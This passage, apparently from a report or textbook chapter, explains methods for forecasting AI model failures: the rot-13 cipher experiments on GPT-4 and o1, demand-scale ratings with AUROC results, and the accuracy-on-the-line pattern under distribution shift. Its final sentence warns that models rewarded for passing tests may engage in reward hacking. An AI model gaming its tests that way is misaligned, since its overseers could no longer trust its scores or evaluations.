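In an invented example, a coded message stands for an odd sentence, but a common sentence would look similar in code. A model with a perfect grasp of the cipher would give the common sentence zero probability of producing this message, and so would rule it out however common it was. A model with an imperfect grasp might treat the odd sentence as 20 times as likely to produce the message. If the common sentence is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text, multiplying the two factors favours it by 5 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models'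 errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

An unlikely input should matter less than an unlikely answer. It causes trouble only when the model was trained too little on those particular words. An unlikely answer can have the same problem, and the model also tends to favor likelier answers whenever it is uncertain.

### The cipher experiment

The main test used a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. People use it in online forums to hide spoilers, so it is fairly common in Internet text. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site as the likely answers. They replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length to make a medium set, then shuffled the words in each medium sentence to make an unlikely set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became a sentence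 about dogs climbing a jungle in the medium set, and the words of that sentence were shuffled for the unlikely set.

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones. It also did much worse when each letter had moved 2 places instead of 13, a cipher that is no harder but about 60 times rarer online. To test whether the models failed because they process text in chunks larger than letters and so can't spell, the researchers asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words. It got 99.9 per cent right.

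A designer could have used the second prediction to forecast that GPT-4 would fail on every unlikely sentence and succeed on every likely one. With 100 sentences of each kind, she would have predicted 87 of the 136 failures (a hit rate of 0.64) and raised 13 false alarms among the 64 successes (a rate of 0.20). Her sensitivity index would have been 0.72, about the same as the novices who used SHERPA achieved. This score overstates how well the theory predicts failures, because it leaves out sentences that fall between a news report and a jumble, as most real text does.

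Under the theory, errors should also drift towards more ordinary text. In one case, GPT-4 changed the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Errors like this are easy to miss because the result reads well. A designer whose model copies names, part numbers or doses could expect more mistakes in the unusual ones, and could have ordinary software do the copying instead.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. They used plain instructions and acknowledge that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy a lot. They also picked tasks on which they expected the models to make errors, so the experiments don't show how often people run into the problem. Their full list of eleven effects also includes sensitivity to wording and the inability to revise text already written. The list is also a taxonomy,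 but it sorts failures by the features of a model's design or training that cause them.

### The same test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because OpenAI had further trained it, using reinforcement learning, to work through problems in a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. If next-word prediction caused the errors, this extra training might have removed them.

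McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that optimizing for reasoning had removed only some of these failures. On the shift cipher, an early version of o1 got 92 per cent right for the most likely answers and 47 per cent for the least likely. The same forecast as before, applied to equal numbers from each group, would have a sensitivity index of 0.77. The model was much better than GPT-4, but the probability of the answer was still a good guide to where it would fail.

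Task rarity had a weaker effect. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, but it got nearly everything right, so these tests could no longer reveal a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at the common cipher than at a rare one, except when the answers were very likely.

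The length of o1's hidden reasoning was another measure of difficulty. The model scored 100 per cent on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent on those made from the second letters, but the second kind took far more tokens, the pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. A designer who pays by the token would therefore pay more for the second kind, despite the nearly equal accuracy. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, o1 used almost the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions.

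This result comes from one model from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the effect persists in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which have had much more training of this kind. Many of these models can also run code, and a few lines of Python will decode a jumble as reliably as they decode a news report. McCoy and colleagues had suggested this remedy.

### Rating what a task demands

Word probabilities explain a narrow range of errors. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model will succeed on any written question. They rate the question's demands, measure the model's abilities, and compare the two.

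They rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The levels roughly reflect how few people could answer. At level 3, for example, it would take a group of about 1,000 people to be 95 per cent sure that at least one could. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

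GPT-4o, a language model, assigns the ratings using a written guide to each scale, with three examples per level. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 published benchmarks, and the researchers then gave these questions to 15 models.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, found by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rate at each level. A question counts only if it has no higher rating on any other scale, because otherwise a failure might have a different cause. For the largest Llama model's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3.

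This number has an advantage over a benchmark score because it doesn't depend on how many of the questions are hard. The Llama model got 62 per cent of those questions right. Adding 500 copies of the hardest ones would lower its score to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. Abilities above 5 are less certain, since the scales stop there. The researchers assume that every model fails at an imaginary level 20 and give this point half the weight in the fit, so the assumption affects the results for the strongest models.

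### One question worked through

The final version appeared in *Nature* under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). A table in its supplement compares the demand ratings of a medical question about a 58-year-old man with a hypothetical model that has an ability of 4 on every scale. The model's chance of success on each scale is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's demand.

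| Demand | Scales with this rating | Chance of success on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, including spatial reasoning | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2, including verbal expression | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6, including quantitative reasoning | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3, including logical reasoning | 0.73 |
| 4 | Natural sciences | 0.50 |
| 5 | Applied sciences, which include medicine | 0.27 |

The table already contains an explanation. If this model fails, medical knowledge is the most likely reason, and spatial reasoning almost certainly isn't.

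To get a single forecast, the researchers combine the 18 chances with the chance of a lucky guess, g:

S = [(p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

They found that r = 0.25 separates successes from failures best. If nobody could guess the answer (g = 0), this model's score is 0.66, so the formula predicts success. If the model knew almost no medicine and had an ability of 1 in applied sciences, its chance on that scale would fall from 0.27 to 0.02. The score would fall only to 0.60, because it averages 19 numbers and one very low number barely changes the average.

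This conflicts with the researchers' simple example, in which a model fails because one of its four abilities is too low. It also helps explain why the formula gives poor probability estimates. For their main method, they instead train a separate random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on each model's results. A tree can learn that a high demand for medical knowledge means failure whatever the other ratings are.

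### How accurate the forecasts are

The researchers measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The first column covers new questions from tasks the method had trained on. For the other two, the researchers kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of training. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

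| What the forecast uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words in the questions | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
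| Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Miller and Tang's six kinds of request | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

(Two captions in the supplement appear to be swapped. The last three rows follow the comparison figures printed in those captions.)

The 19 ratings work best on unfamiliar material, where a designer most needs a forecast. Using them also takes little computation once someone has rated the questions. Training took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model that reads the questions.

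GPT-4o rated how hard each question was from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this difficulty rating predicted failures slightly better than the trained language model and only 0.05 worse than all 19 ratings together. On new tasks, the full set was better by 0.11. The other scales therefore improve prediction, but a designer who only wants to know which questions are risky could start with the difficulty rating.

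The last two rows report a rare direct test of taxonomies as predictors. Bloom's taxonomy sorts questions by what a student must do, such as recall or evaluate, and Miller and Tang's sorts chatbot requests into kinds such as summarising and technical help. Both predicted less well than the single rating of difficulty. They classify tasks rather than failures, but the result suggests that a task's difficulty is more informative to a designer than its type.

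An AUROC must be converted before it can be compared with a sensitivity index. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to an index of at most about 0.68, and 0.84 to at most about 0.76. That is close to what the SHERPA novices reached, on a very different problem. People seem to be much worse at predicting a model's successes and failures without help. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

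The forecasts are also well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of questions with a predicted success rate of 70 per cent are answered correctly. On new benchmarks, the predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model. Good calibration helps a designer decide when a human should check an answer.

Reasoning models were harder to predict. The AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. The researchers think forecasts get worse on new material mainly because the training questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. Few of the questions were also hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and this shortage must be worse for current models, which are far stronger than any of the 15.

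The same group repeated the analysis with other models as raters. With DeepSeek-V3, the results hardly changed (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74), and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, so its predictability didn't come from rating its own test. The results were somewhat worse with a much smaller Llama model. These checks are useful, but replication would require an independent group to try the method on new models and questions.

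### From familiar data to new data

A hospital may want to forecast an X-ray model's overall accuracy on the wards. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a pattern that can provide this forecast. When they plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on data from a different source, the points lay close to a line. The pattern held for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife-camera pictures, and depended little on the models' design, the amount of training data or the length of training.

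Suppose one of the hospital's earlier models scored 80 per cent on radiology images and 65 per cent on ward images, and another scored 90 per cent and 77 per cent. A line through these two points predicts that a new model that scores 85 per cent on radiology images will score about 71 per cent on ward images.

To draw the line, a doctor has to label ward images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the share of images on which two models give the same answer tends to follow a line with a similar slope. Measuring this agreement requires no labels, so the hospital could save some of the doctor's time by estimating the slope from unlabelled images.

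The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images called Camelyon17. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that it can reverse, so that the models that score best on familiar data do worst on new data. Noisy training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can use the irrelevant features to fit noisy examples, which causes errors on new data. The reversal can also happen when a model learns a shortcut.

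The hospital's model had learned a shortcut, which was to associate the look of images from portable machines with pneumonia. A model that relied on this shortcut more heavily would score higher in radiology but raise more false alarms on the wards. The line could then be most misleading for the kind of failure the hospital needs to foresee. The model's designer can't tell from the radiology scores whether this is happening, so she still needs some labelled ward images.

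### Numerical forecasts on the four tests

The demand scales can profile every wrong answer to a written question, because any written question can be rated. But the ratings don't show how the model failed. The medical question would have the same ratings whether the model invented a dose, made an arithmetic slip or refused to answer. The theory of next-word prediction covers much less, and doesn't apply to Waymo's school bus failures or the break-in at Hugging Face.

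Agreement between raters is good. Zhou and colleagues had five people apply the scales and compared the spread of their ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. On the resulting index, which isn't comparable with kappa and has a usual threshold of 0.7, the people averaged 0.83. GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the rating they settled on together. Agreement is easier because many questions make no demand at all on a given scale. The other two approaches don't need raters, because software can calculate how probable a sentence is or how many images a model got right.

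These methods are strongest at predicting failures in advance. Their forecasts can turn out wrong, and they count successes as well as failures, so anyone can calculate a false alarm rate, which few of the taxonomies allow.

The link to a remedy is usually weak. As with the over-optimisation formulas of Gao and colleagues, a designer can use a line or a probability to decide when to stop relying on a model, but not to find out what went wrong. She can send the risky questions to a better model or a person, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, but that avoids the failure instead of repairing it. The demand profile is a little more useful. In their results, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved with training to reason step by step. A designer whose questions fail for lack of medical knowledge should therefore try a larger model or give the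 model a reference work, and probably shouldn't expect much from longer reasoning.

*Embers of Autoregression* does best on this test because its predictions come from a mechanism. If a model fails because it produces likely words instead of correct ones, the designer should give the part of the task that needs an exact answer to software whose output doesn't depend on how likely the words are.

### When the model is replaced

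A prediction about people can last for decades, but AI developers may replace a model within months. Byrne and Bovair tested their account of the post-completion error in 1997, and Li, Blandford and colleagues could build on it in 2008 because human memory hadn't changed. Zhou and colleagues give an example of how quickly findings about AI models can date. One group analysed the scores of many language models and found three underlying abilities. A few months later, another group did a similar analysis with different models and found one.

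Their method is designed to limit this problem. The ratings belong to the questions, so they stay valid when a new model arrives. Each new model still needs its own ability profile and trained forecast, though a reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profile and takes less work. The ratings that matter most also differ between model families. Knowledge of natural science ranked fourth for DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models but wasn't among the top ten for the OpenAI models. A designer who kept the old forecast for a new family would therefore be relying on the wrong ratings. The scales also need new levels once models succeed at level 5, and the researchers propose to add these without changing the existing ones.

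The line relating performance on familiar data to performance on new data isn't specific to one model, so a designer can apply it to a new model straight away. This works only if the new model resembles those used to fit the line. A model trained on images from the wards, for example, could do much better there than a designer would predict from its radiology score.

McCoy and colleagues used next-word training to predict only which cases would be harder for a model. Their prediction held for both GPT-4 and o1, although o1 was trained differently and the two models had different error rates. They conclude from o1 that a full analysis has to consider every kind of training a model has had. A designer who wants to reuse their prediction should therefore ask what training has been added since. If a new model's developers rewarded it for passing tests, she should expect fewer of the old errors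 with rare words and should also check for reward hacking.
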